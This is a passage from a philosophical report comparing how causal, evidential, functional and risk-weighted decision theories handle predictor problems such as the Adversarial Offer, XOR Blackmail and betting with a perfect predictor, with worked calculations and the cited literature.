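Few people would bet €100,000 on a fair coin toss to win another €100,000. Ordinary expected utility theory can explain this, since losing that much would hurt most people more than winning it would help. Solomon discusses a more controversial kind of caution, which applies to utility itself rather than to money. Suppose a free lottery has 100 tickets. Ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay 2 units of utility and the rest pay 1, for an average of 1.09. Many people would still prefer a guaranteed 1 unit.

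The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this preference. To calculate an option's risk-weighted expected utility:

1. Rank its possible outcomes from worst to best, and start with the utility of the worst.
2. For each step up to a better outcome, find the probability p of getting at least that outcome.
3. Multiply the increase in utility at that step by r(p), where r represents the agent's attitude to risk, and add the result to the total.

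If r(p) = p, the total is ordinary expected utility. Solomon's example of a risk-averse function is r(p) = p², which shrinks every probability between 0 and 1. Under this function, the lottery is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than the guaranteed 1.

A causal theorist can use this formula with unconditional credences. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then worth r(c) × $1,000,000, where c is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as before.

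Solomon applies the rule to the Frustrater, where the agent can take either of two boxes that share $100 or an envelope containing $40. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 that it predicted each box. Box A then has a 0.75 probability of containing at least $50 and a 0.25 probability of containing $100, so it is worth

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

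Box B is worth the same, and the envelope is worth $40, so she takes the envelope. With r(p) = p, each box would be worth $50.

Solomon thinks the envelope appeals to people because they are risk-averse, and he leaves open whether risk aversion is rational. A causal theorist can adopt the risk-weighted formula if it is, and otherwise dismiss the envelope's appeal as the same mistake people make about the lottery.

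The formula doesn't always rank the envelope first, and Solomon claims only that a risk-averse causal theorist will sometimes choose the safe option. If the agent thinks the Frustrater is equally likely to have predicted A and B, each box is worth more than $40 to her once she is over 77% confident that the envelope was predicted. Under deliberational CDT, with a predictor who is 90% accurate, she ends up indifferent between the three options, about 85% inclined to take the envelope and 7% inclined to take each box.

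Solomon also uses the formula to respond to the Two Rooms case, where the agent chooses between $35 and facing the Frustrater in Room 2. He argues that if she is going to take the envelope, she expects $40 from Room 2, so she will go in.

His own figures count against this answer. Spencer's argument is about an agent who knows how she chooses. If she knew that she would take the envelope, she would be 90% confident that the Frustrater had foreseen it. Each box would then be worth $45.25, so she would take a box instead. Suppose she deliberates until her credences settle, and the probability that she takes the envelope really is 85%. She would then leave Room 2 with nothing about 13% of the time. Under r(p) = p², entering is worth only about $30, so she takes the $35. Solomon's answer does work if the Frustrater is less than about 77% accurate, because she can then be sure of taking the envelope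 without preferring a box.

### Selling boxes to a risk-averse buyer

Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer. The calculations below are this report's own and apply his rule to that case, again with r(p) = p². If the prize is M dollars and q is the buyer's credence that a box is full, buying the box is worth M × q² − 1 dollars to him, because he loses $1 at worst, and the prospect of getting M dollars more than that is weighted by r(q) = q².

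Suppose he gives each box a credence of one half of being full, which his risk aversion weights at 0.25. With the $3 prize, he values buying a box at 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −$0.25, so he refuses. But he always gives at least one box a credence of one half or more, so he will buy if the prize is above $4. The seller profits on average from any prize below 1/(1 − a) dollars, where a is her accuracy, so if she is right more than 75% of the time, she can choose a prize at which he buys and she profits. If she is right 90% of the time and offers $5, he values buying the better box at $0.25 or more, but the box he buys contains $0.50 on average, so she makes an average of $0.50 from the $1 he pays.

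Adding boxes lowers the accuracy the seller needs, as it does with a risk-neutral buyer. With ten boxes, the buyer always gives some box at least a 90% probability of being full, so he will accept any prize above $1.23. A seller who predicts correctly a quarter of the time can offer $1.30 and average about two and a half cents of profit per sale.

Risk aversion also makes the opt-out fee more profitable. If the seller offers $5 and is right 90% of the time, the buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will be full only 10% of the time. Leaving the offer open is therefore worth 5 × 0.1² − 1 = −$0.95 to him. She can charge him $0.90 to cancel it, whereas selling him a box would earn her only $0.50 on average.

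Even with the $3 prize and 75% accuracy, refusing isn't stable. If the seller's two possible mistakes are equally likely, a buyer who is certain that he will refuse thinks each box is 87.5% likely to be full. Each box is then worth 3 × 0.875² − 1 = $1.30 to him, so he wants to buy. At least one box is worth buying whenever his credence that she predicted a refusal exceeds about 15%. Under deliberational CDT, his inclinations settle at about 5% for refusing and 48% for each box. If these are the real probabilities of his choices, he buys a box 95% of the time.

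Solomon's explanation of the envelope's appeal is also less convincing here. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral, and many people still think he should refuse. They think so because he will lose money on average, which matters even to a risk-neutral buyer.

### Evaluating each option by its worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest letting the buyer consider several assignments of credence at once, because it may be unrealistic to expect him to have one exact credence about which box the seller left empty.

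Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, motivates this approach with an urn of 100 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Someone with precise credences might give yellow and blue 0.35 each, which would make yellow a better bet than red. Yet many people prefer to bet on red, where they know the odds. Bradley represents their uncertainty by a set of probability functions that give red 0.3 and yellow anything from 0 to 0.7.

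An agent with a set of credence functions, instead of a single one, needs a new rule for choosing. The maxmin rule recommends the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions in the set is highest. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) models this rule as a game against a bookie who picks a function from the set.

Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer considers two credence functions. The first assigns 0.7 to the seller having predicted B1, 0.2 to B2 and 0.1 to no purchase. The second swaps the figures for B1 and B2.

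| | U-value if B1 is probably empty | U-value if B2 is probably empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.10 | +$1.40 | −$0.10 |
| Buy B2 | +$1.40 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under either function alone, the agent should buy a box, but which box depends on the function, so the maxmin rule recommends refusing both. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every function. For example, if the credence that the opaque box is full ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, one-boxing is worth $10,000 in the worst case and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

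The set of credences has to be wide enough to protect the buyer. If his credence that the seller predicted B1 ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, buying B1 is worth at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys. He is safe if the set includes the credences he would have if he were certain of buying B1 and those he would have if he were certain of buying B2. The worst case for each purchase is then no better than its V-value (its expected value according to EDT), so he will never buy at a price that makes the V-value negative.

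But the buyer's uncertainty is mainly about what he will do, and he can end it by deciding. Once he is certain that he will refuse, every probability function in his set should give at least a 75% probability to both boxes being full. Buying either box is then worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. So a maxmin buyer who realizes he is about to refuse wants to buy. He can avoid this by keeping the set he had before deliberating, but Schwarz objects to versions of CDT that rely on the agent's earlier credences.

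The rescue also depends on maxmin, because sets of credences alone don't make refusing permissible. Isaac Levi's rule, for example, permits an option only if it is best under at least one credence function in the set. Under every function, at least one of the boxes has a U-value of at least $0.50, so refusing is never best and Levi's rule forbids it.

### The cost of rejecting both bets

The two boxes are roughly complementary bets, meaning one wins when the other loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some people think a rational agent should always accept one bet from such a pair. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single credence function does this, which is how a follower of CDT loses money in the Adversarial Offer.

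Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shows what refusing both can cost. An agent will be offered two bets on whether it will rain, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose the agent's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has a lowest expected value of −$5, at 80%, and Bet B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, at 10%. If she evaluates each bet separately by the maxmin rule, she rejects both and misses a certain $5, even though she knew from the start that she would be offered both. Elga finds this plainly irrational and concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

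A maxmin agent who looks ahead can avoid this result. She accepts Bet A because she knows she would then accept Bet B, which would turn her risky position into a certain $5. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't do the same, because the rules allow him only one box. The two boxes together would cost him $2 and contain at least $3, but since he can't buy both, he doesn't miss a certain gain by refusing.

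Bradley denies that a rational agent must accept one bet from every complementary pair. She may be unwilling to bet on yellow because she has little evidence about it, but this gives her no reason to bet heavily against it. Suppose she would pay nothing for a bet on yellow or for a bet on blue. If she had to take one side of every bet, she would pay 90p for a £1 bet against yellow, 90p for one against blue and 60p for one against red. She would spend £2.40 and get back £2 whatever colour came up. She avoids this Dutch book by taking neither side of the bets on yellow and blue.

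Maxmin agents can still lose money in other ways. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second will land heads is one half. After seeing the first, the agent has no idea how likely heads is on the second, so her probabilities for it range from 0 to 1. If she doesn't look ahead, she might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the second toss lands heads. Whichever way the first toss landed, the ticket would then be worth nothing to her in the worst case, and she would sell it for 5 cents. An agent who foresaw the second offer wouldn't buy the ticket.

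Grünwald and Halpern show that this kind of inconsistency can't arise if every observation is possible and the set meets a condition called rectangularity. Roughly, rectangularity requires the set to contain every combination of its probabilities for the first toss with its conditional probabilities for the second. But to meet this condition, the set would have to include a probability function on which the second toss is certain to land heads, so the agent would be giving up her knowledge that the coin is fair.

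### Policy-CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer's third suggestion deals with the Opt-Out case, in which the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid his own purchase on Tuesday. He can't commit to a choice on Monday, but he could adopt a rule of doing on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday. They call this policy-CDT and compare it to the theory that Fisher defends in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Followers of EDT can also evaluate either acts or policies. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) find that EDT extends to a series of actions in two natural ways, depending on whether the agent updates on its next action or on its entire policy, while CDT has only one natural extension.

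The buyer has four policies, and the last three all include declining to pay the fee.

| Policy | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying nothing is $0.20 better than opting out in every column, so policy-CDT never recommends paying the fee. For the same reason, an agent following policy-CDT avoids any sure loss if one of its policies is to decline everything and lose nothing, as in Psycho Insurance.

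Policy-CDT still recommends buying a box, though. The last three rows are the original Adversarial Offer, so one of the two purchases still has a U-value of at least $0.50. The buyer keeps his twenty cents on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than a follower of ordinary CDT pays to opt out. And if the seller makes only the original offer, the buyer has just one choice to make, so policy-CDT and ordinary CDT recommend the same thing.

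### The peppermint and the buyer's wife

Policy-CDT needs a rule for when the agent would have made its commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the rule that the commitment comes before the first decision in the problem. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem, with the opaque box filled according to the scan. On Thursday, a commitment to one-boxing would cause the predictor to fill the box, so policy-CDT recommends one-boxing on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision comes after the scan, and policy-CDT recommends two-boxing. A causal theorist will find it hard to accept that such a trivial decision could change the recommendation.

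The buyer would also refuse the Adversarial Offer if he had decided whether to eat a peppermint before the seller studied him. His best commitment at that point would have been to refuse both boxes, which is worth $0, compared with −$0.25 for committing to buy either. Without that irrelevant choice, he would accept the offer.

One could remove this oddity by always evaluating policies from a time before the prediction, even if the agent had no decision to make then. But policy-CDT would then recommend one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem too, so it would not suit a causal theorist who wants to keep two-boxing.

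Elga makes a related objection to agents who try to protect themselves by planning. Sally, who cares only about money, has imprecise credences about rain. If she has rejected Bet A, her plan requires her to accept Bet B, but if she is offered only Bet B, she may reject it. Bet B has the same consequences for her in both cases, and her beliefs about rain are the same, so Elga argues that accepting it can't be rationally required in one case and optional in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as implausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice" reply that people who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. That reply has some force when breaking a plan leads to a sure loss, but it doesn't explain why a peppermint should matter.

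Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend in the variant where the buyer's wife decides whether to pay the fee. If each of them has a separate policy, the husband's first decision is on Tuesday, so he buys a box. His wife foresees this and pays $0.20, and the couple suffer the sure loss that policy-CDT was supposed to prevent. If they share a policy, she declines to pay, but defenders of policy-CDT must then explain why two people should count as one agent.

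## How evidential and functional reasoning refuse the offer

Policy-CDT still has the buyer take a box on Tuesday because it holds the seller's prediction fixed while he compares policies. Theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem don't hold it fixed. Oesterheld and Conitzer list EDT and several newer theories that, as they understand them, all recommend refusing both boxes. EDT and FDT reach this recommendation by different calculations, and they can disagree if the seller changes how she predicts.

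### The three options under EDT

EDT values each option at the amount the buyer should expect if he learned that he had chosen it.

| Option | Probability that the box is full, given the choice | V-value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | 0.25 | 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 | 0.25 | 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | (no box bought) | $0 |

It doesn't matter how the seller's mistakes are divided, because any wrong prediction leaves the purchased box full.

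The V-value of a purchase is the seller's average profit with the sign reversed. If her accuracy is a and the prize is M dollars, a purchase is worth (1 − a) × M − 1 dollars to the buyer, and she makes 1 − (1 − a) × M on average. So as long as they agree about her accuracy, she can't find a prize at which a follower of EDT wants to buy and she makes money on average. If she cut the price to $0.70, he would buy, and she would lose an average of five cents per sale.

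Refusing is also stable under EDT. A buyer who has decided to refuse thinks the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes, so under CDT each box looks like a bargain. Under EDT, he reasons that if he buys B1 after all, she probably predicted that and left B1 empty.

In the Opt-Out case, an evidential or functional reasoner values a purchase at −$0.25 on both days, so he expects on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. Unlike a follower of CDT, he has no later choice to guard against. Leaving the offer open is worth $0 to him, and paying to cancel it is worth −$0.20. He therefore keeps his money on both days, as Schwarz also says of EDT agents.

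### When the buyer knows as much as the seller

EDT recommends refusing only because buying a box is evidence about the prediction. A buyer who knows enough about himself may already have that evidence, just as the smoker in the tickle defence has already noticed his craving.

Suppose the seller scans people on Sunday to see which option they are leaning towards, and predicts that they will follow that leaning. Three quarters of them do, and the leanings are evenly spread, so she is right 75% of the time whichever option a person chooses. A buyer who noticed on Sunday that he was leaning towards B1, and who knows how she predicts, can work out that B1 is empty and B2 is full. He learns nothing more about the boxes from his choice, so B1 is worth −$1 and B2 is worth $2 under both EDT and CDT, and followers of both theories buy B2.

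When the buyer's choice gives him no evidence about the seller's prediction, EDT and CDT value the boxes alike, and he has no reason to expect a loss. Let p1, p2 and p0 again be his credences that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. In this case, p1 is also the probability that she is right given that he buys B1, and likewise for the other two. These probabilities add up to 1, but they would add up to 2.25 if she were 75% accurate whichever option he chose. So a buyer who already has all the seller's information can't also believe the accuracy figure that the Adversarial Offer stipulates. At least one box has a 50% or greater chance of being full given that he buys it, so he can expect to profit from that box.

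Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem requires that nothing participants know, including an inclination they feel while deliberating, changes the probability that the prediction is correct given their choice. A follower of EDT will refuse the Adversarial Offer only if the same condition holds.

The buyer may also have partial self-knowledge. Suppose he knows that he was leaning towards B1. With probability s, the seller foresees his final choice, and otherwise she predicts that he will follow his leaning. B1 is then certain to be empty if he buys it, and B2 is empty only if she foresaw that he would change his mind. The V-value of B2 is therefore 3 × (1 − s) − 1 = 2 − 3s dollars. He buys B2 if s = 0.5, since it is worth $0.50, but refuses it if s = 0.75, since it is worth −$0.25. A seller who runs his whole deliberation in advance has a high s, because she knows his final choice before he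 has finished thinking and can know it himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different problem, about the end of deliberation. They claim that an EDT agent who is certain it will perform an act will perform it whatever else it knows, because it gives the alternatives probability zero and can't condition on them. On their view, a buyer who somehow became certain that he would take B1 would then take it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), doesn't see why this follows. He points out that many philosophers deny that such conditional values are undefined, and even if they are undefined, he knows no reason to rank an undefined value below every number.

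We could avoid certainty by giving the buyer a small chance of buying a box by accident. But the limit on EDT returns if the seller foresees decisions and not accidents. Once the buyer has decided to refuse, he thinks that an accidental purchase of B1 would probably get him a full box. If her mistakes are evenly divided, that purchase has a V-value of about $1.63, the same as its U-value, so buying looks better than refusing. EDT reliably recommends refusing only if the 75% figure applies however he comes to buy a box.

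### Setting the output of the procedure

FDT asks instead what would happen if the buyer's decision procedure had a given output. Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem using a diagram of variables, one of which represents whether the predictor is accurate. Their method carries over to the Adversarial Offer as follows:

1. The buyer's model of the situation includes a variable for the output of his decision procedure when it faces this offer. Its possible values are "buy B1", "buy B2" and "buy nothing".
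2. That output appears in two places. It determines what he does today, and it also determines what the seller's model of him did yesterday.
3. A separate variable has a 0.75 probability of "accurate" and a 0.25 probability of "inaccurate". If it is "accurate", the seller's prediction matches the output.
4. To evaluate buying B1, he sets the output to "buy B1" and updates everything that depends on it. He leaves the accuracy variable alone.
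5. With probability 0.75, the seller predicted B1 and left it empty, so he loses $1. With probability 0.25, she predicted something else and put $3 in B1, so he gains $2. The value is 0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.
6. Setting the output to "buy B2" gives −$0.25 in the same way, and "buy nothing" gives $0.

A follower of FDT refuses the offer. In the causal diagrams of MacDermott and colleagues, an FDT agent intervenes on the rule that produces the decision, not on the decision itself, so both the decision and the prediction change.

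This doesn't require the choice to affect the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, but if one displays 7336, so will the other, provided both work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. An unreliable calculator weakens the connection without destroying it. For example, a seller might run a perfect copy of the buyer's procedure five times out of eight and otherwise pick one of the three predictions at random. If the output is "buy B1", she predicts B1 with probability 0.625 + 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.75.

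If the seller always runs a perfect copy, the three outputs are worth −$1, −$1 and $0. A follower of FDT chooses a single output for both the buyer and the copy, so he refuses even if he is certain that he is the real buyer.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. Under this version, paying the fee in the Opt-Out case is worth −$0.20, declining it and buying a box is worth −$0.25, and refusing both offers is worth $0. So FDT also recommends refusing both.

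### A seller who relies on statistics

These calculations assume that the seller's prediction depends on the buyer's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that correlation alone is enough for such dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo. For the same reason, a follower of FDT smokes if a gene causes both the taste for smoking and cancer.

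The seller could also predict the buyer's choice from a gene with two equally common forms. Among people who buy a box, 75% of those with the first form choose B1 and 75% of those with the second choose B2. She tests a hair from the buyer's coat and puts nothing in the box that people with his form usually choose. He knows how she predicts but not which form he has.

Under EDT, buying B1 is evidence that he has the first form, so B1 is 75% likely to be empty and has a V-value of −$0.25. He refuses, just as he would if she had run a copy of him. Under FDT, setting the output of his decision procedure to "buy B1" leaves the probability that he has the first form at one half, because the gene doesn't run or model that procedure. B1 is then worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and so is B2. FDT therefore seems to recommend buying a box, and if the gene predicts his choice as well as it predicts other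 people's, he loses $0.25 on average.

A seller could also combine the two methods, running a copy of the buyer's decision procedure with probability d and otherwise using the gene. A follower of FDT then values buying either box at 1.5 × (1 − d) − 1 dollars, which is positive if d is less than one third. If d is one quarter, he expects to gain about $0.13. But the seller's overall accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 81.25%, so he loses about $0.44 on average.

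Statistics are probably the easiest way to predict people, and Neal thinks somebody could build a Newcomb predictor today that uses them. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most instances of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing is part of the theory's motivation. If that is right, FDT also fails to protect the buyer from many of the sellers he might plausibly meet.

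Proponents of FDT could reply that the statistics come from people who also make decisions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents FDT as a theory about the output of a function that several systems may implement. So if the seller's data came from earlier followers of FDT who faced the same offer with the same information, setting the output to "buy B1" would change their choices, the statistics and her prediction. A follower of FDT would then refuse. But most people in a typical data set don't follow FDT, and it is unclear how similar their reasoning must be to an FDT follower's for this reply to work.

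Proponents could also question the correlation. People who run the same procedure on the same inputs all make the same choice, so a gene can't separate those who buy B1 from those who buy B2 unless it changes the procedure or its inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about using the smoking problem to test EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. A follower of FDT could therefore doubt that statistics about other people apply to him. That doubt is reasonable in the gene example, but it contradicts the Adversarial Offer's stipulation that the buyer believes the seller is 75% accurate.

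A more drastic reply would be to count the gene itself as a source of dependence. This would give the right answer in the Adversarial Offer, but a follower of FDT would then have to treat the smoking gene the same way and abstain from smoking, so FDT would lose one of its main claimed advantages over EDT.

### Where dependence begins

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. Suppose the seller gradually improves her method, starting with one gene, then adding thousands of facts about the buyer's brain, and ending with a working model of his deliberation. She could adjust how often she follows the method so that her accuracy stays at 75% throughout. At some point FDT must switch from recommending buying to recommending refusing, although the buyer's chance of getting a full box hasn't changed. MacAskill adds that there may be no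 fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, in which case nothing settles where the switch occurs.

Defenders of FDT answer that small physical changes can also reverse CDT's advice. CDT recommends buying if the seller fills the boxes a moment before the buyer chooses. If she instead observes the choice and fills them a moment afterwards, still making a mistake a quarter of the time, the choice causes the contents and CDT recommends refusing. This is a good reply to the complaint about small changes, but it doesn't answer the worry about algorithms. We can usually tell whether the seller filled the boxes before or after the choice, but it is much harder to tell whether a program that weighs thousands of facts about a brain is running that brain's decision procedure.

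A commenter on the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* suggests a practical test. Two programs count as running the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. On this view, an agent should assume that its own source code outputs "one-box", see what else it can infer about the prediction, and act accordingly. The commenter denies that this relies on statistical correlation. But if the buyer assumes that he will buy B1, he can also infer that he probably has the first form of the gene. The test therefore needs a rule about which inferences count, which is what the critics were asking for.

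*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question of when two algorithms match. It accepts that FDT may be poorly defined, but argues that well-defined variants can achieve what FDT was meant to.

### Supposing an impossible output

FDT has a further problem even if the seller runs an exact copy of the buyer's procedure. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the buyer's procedure outputs "buy nothing", then to evaluate buying B1 he must suppose that it outputs "buy B1", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336.

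Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, everything follows from a falsehood, so it would be true both that the box would be empty if the procedure output "buy B1" and that it would be full. The buyer also couldn't keep his other mathematical beliefs and still have coherent probabilities, since some of those beliefs entail that the supposition is false.

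Schwarz also asks what else should change when the buyer imagines a different output. Suppose the seller tested her copy using blue boxes, but the buyer's boxes are red, so the two inputs differ. If he imagines his procedure outputting "buy B1" for red boxes, should he imagine the same output for blue ones? If not, her prediction stays fixed and he has CDT's reason to buy. Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option".

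Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent only needs to answer the narrower question of how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's procedure had a different output. For now, their formula must be given a diagram of what depends on the procedure's output, much as CDT must be given a diagram of causes. Step 2 of the calculation for the Adversarial Offer accordingly just assumes that the seller's model depends on the procedure.

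In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek also treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles (claims about what would be true if something impossible were true) as one of the main challenges for FDT. The essay the commenter replied to goes further, claiming that FDT is too underspecified to make any real recommendations. That seems too strong when the seller runs an exact copy of the agent on identical input, since any version of FDT ought to treat the two outputs as one. The objection is more serious when the seller uses an approximate model or statistics.

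MacDermott and colleagues compare what an agent needs to know to follow each theory. A CDT agent needs to know the effects of its acts, which it could in principle learn from an experiment that randomized choices in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. An FDT agent needs to know what would change if its procedure had a different output, and nobody yet knows how to learn that from observation or experiment. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar people face the same problem and recording what they choose and receive. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a version of EDT that chooses policies without updating on observations is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

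A record of earlier purchases gives a follower of EDT enough reason to refuse the Adversarial Offer, unless he knows something about himself that changes the odds in his own case. This holds whether the seller predicts his choice by running a copy of him or by testing his hair.

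## Problems in which evidential and functional decision theorists lose money

Followers of EDT refuse the Adversarial Offer because buying a box would be bad news about what is in it. But they accept offers where paying looks like good news, even if the payment changes nothing. Followers of FDT avoid some of these losses, but they sometimes give up money they know they could keep.

### Predictors who reward followers of another theory

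Any decision theory does badly against somebody determined to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It gives terrible advice in most problems, but its followers get rich if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Similarly, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts will follow EDT. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner where followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread.

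None of this produces a voluntary loss, because an agent who misses a prize hasn't paid for it. If the mind reader charged a follower of CDT $10 for admission, he would stay at home because he knows he won't win. She could fine him for following CDT, but then he couldn't avoid the fine by choosing differently. To cause a voluntary loss, she needs to make an offer that he should accept according to CDT, and a prize for following a different theory gives him no reason to accept one.

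Yudkowsky and Soares set such problems aside as unfair. Roughly, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem, not on how it reaches its decisions. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished and other agents may escape, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

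### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail ("XOR" is logicians' shorthand for "exactly one of the two"), a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

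- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

The letter states this rule. If the predictor is infallible, paying has a V-value of −$1,000, because a homeowner who gets the letter and pays has no termites. Refusing has a V-value of −$1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

Suppose that such rumours are true 1% of the time.

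| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | −$10,000 |

The homeowner who would pay loses an average of $990 to the sender. The scheme also works with a fallible predictor. At 99% accuracy, the V-value is about −$1,100 for paying and −$500,000 for refusing.

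This is a voluntary loss, since her house would have been in the same condition if she had ignored the letter. The tickle defence doesn't help her. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she pays even if she knows everything about her own motives, because the letter itself links her payment to the termites. Followers of CDT refuse to pay because they can't affect whether the house has termites, and followers of FDT refuse because the output of their decision procedure affects only whether they get a letter.

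Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. A defender of EDT could cite this in reply, but it compares people whose houses already differed before the letter came. A better reply is that a follower of EDT should choose a policy before any letter arrives. At that point, her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites, so she considers only the $990 average cost and decides to refuse. But under standard EDT, she would abandon this policy once she had read the letter. She would keep to it under a version of EDT that selects policies without updating on observations, but that version has drawbacks of its own in counterfactual mugging, discussed below.

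### Betting on the Yankees or the Red Sox

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius describes a series of bets on which followers of EDT seem to lose money repeatedly, so the series resembles a money pump in the loose sense. The Yankees and the Red Sox play many games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Mary must bet on one of the teams before each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
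| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before a bettor chooses a team, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears she will lose, a bet on the Red Sox costs her $1 and a bet on the Yankees costs her $2. Under EDT, she should bet on the Red Sox in both cases, so she loses an average of $0.70 per game. Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of $0.70 per game.

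Arif Ahmed and Huw Price reply that this argument mixes two points of view, as Wells explains in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Before the announcement, Mary expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, but EDT doesn't yet recommend betting on the Red Sox. After the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. EDT therefore never recommends a bet that looks worse given what Mary knows at the time.

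Ahmed compares this to a medical check-up. People are usually ill in the weeks when they have one and well in the weeks when they don't. But someone who has been fainting all weekend already has better evidence that he is ill, so he shouldn't skip the check-up because of these statistics. Likewise, the announcement gives Mary better evidence than the Yankees' record does.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the announcement depends on how Mary will respond to it, while his fainting doesn't depend on how he will respond. Before 90% of the games, a person who always bets on the Yankees hears that she will win, while Mary hears that she will lose.

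A cleverer bettor could exploit this. Suppose the predictor says nothing if neither announcement would come true. The bettor chooses the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, and otherwise chooses the Yankees. When the Yankees are going to win, both announcements would be false, so the predictor stays silent and she wins $1. When the Red Sox are going to win, either announcement would be true, and she wins or loses $2 depending on which she hears. On average, she wins between $0.70 and $1.10 per game.

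Schwarz also rejects Ahmed's defence. He argues that if we judge a decision rule by its expected payoff given what the agent knows when choosing, we are already judging the rule by EDT's standard.

However, followers of CDT may do no better than Mary. If a follower of CDT hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win and are therefore the better bet. If she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better. Wells shows that a follower of CDT who foresees this would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, as would a follower of EDT.

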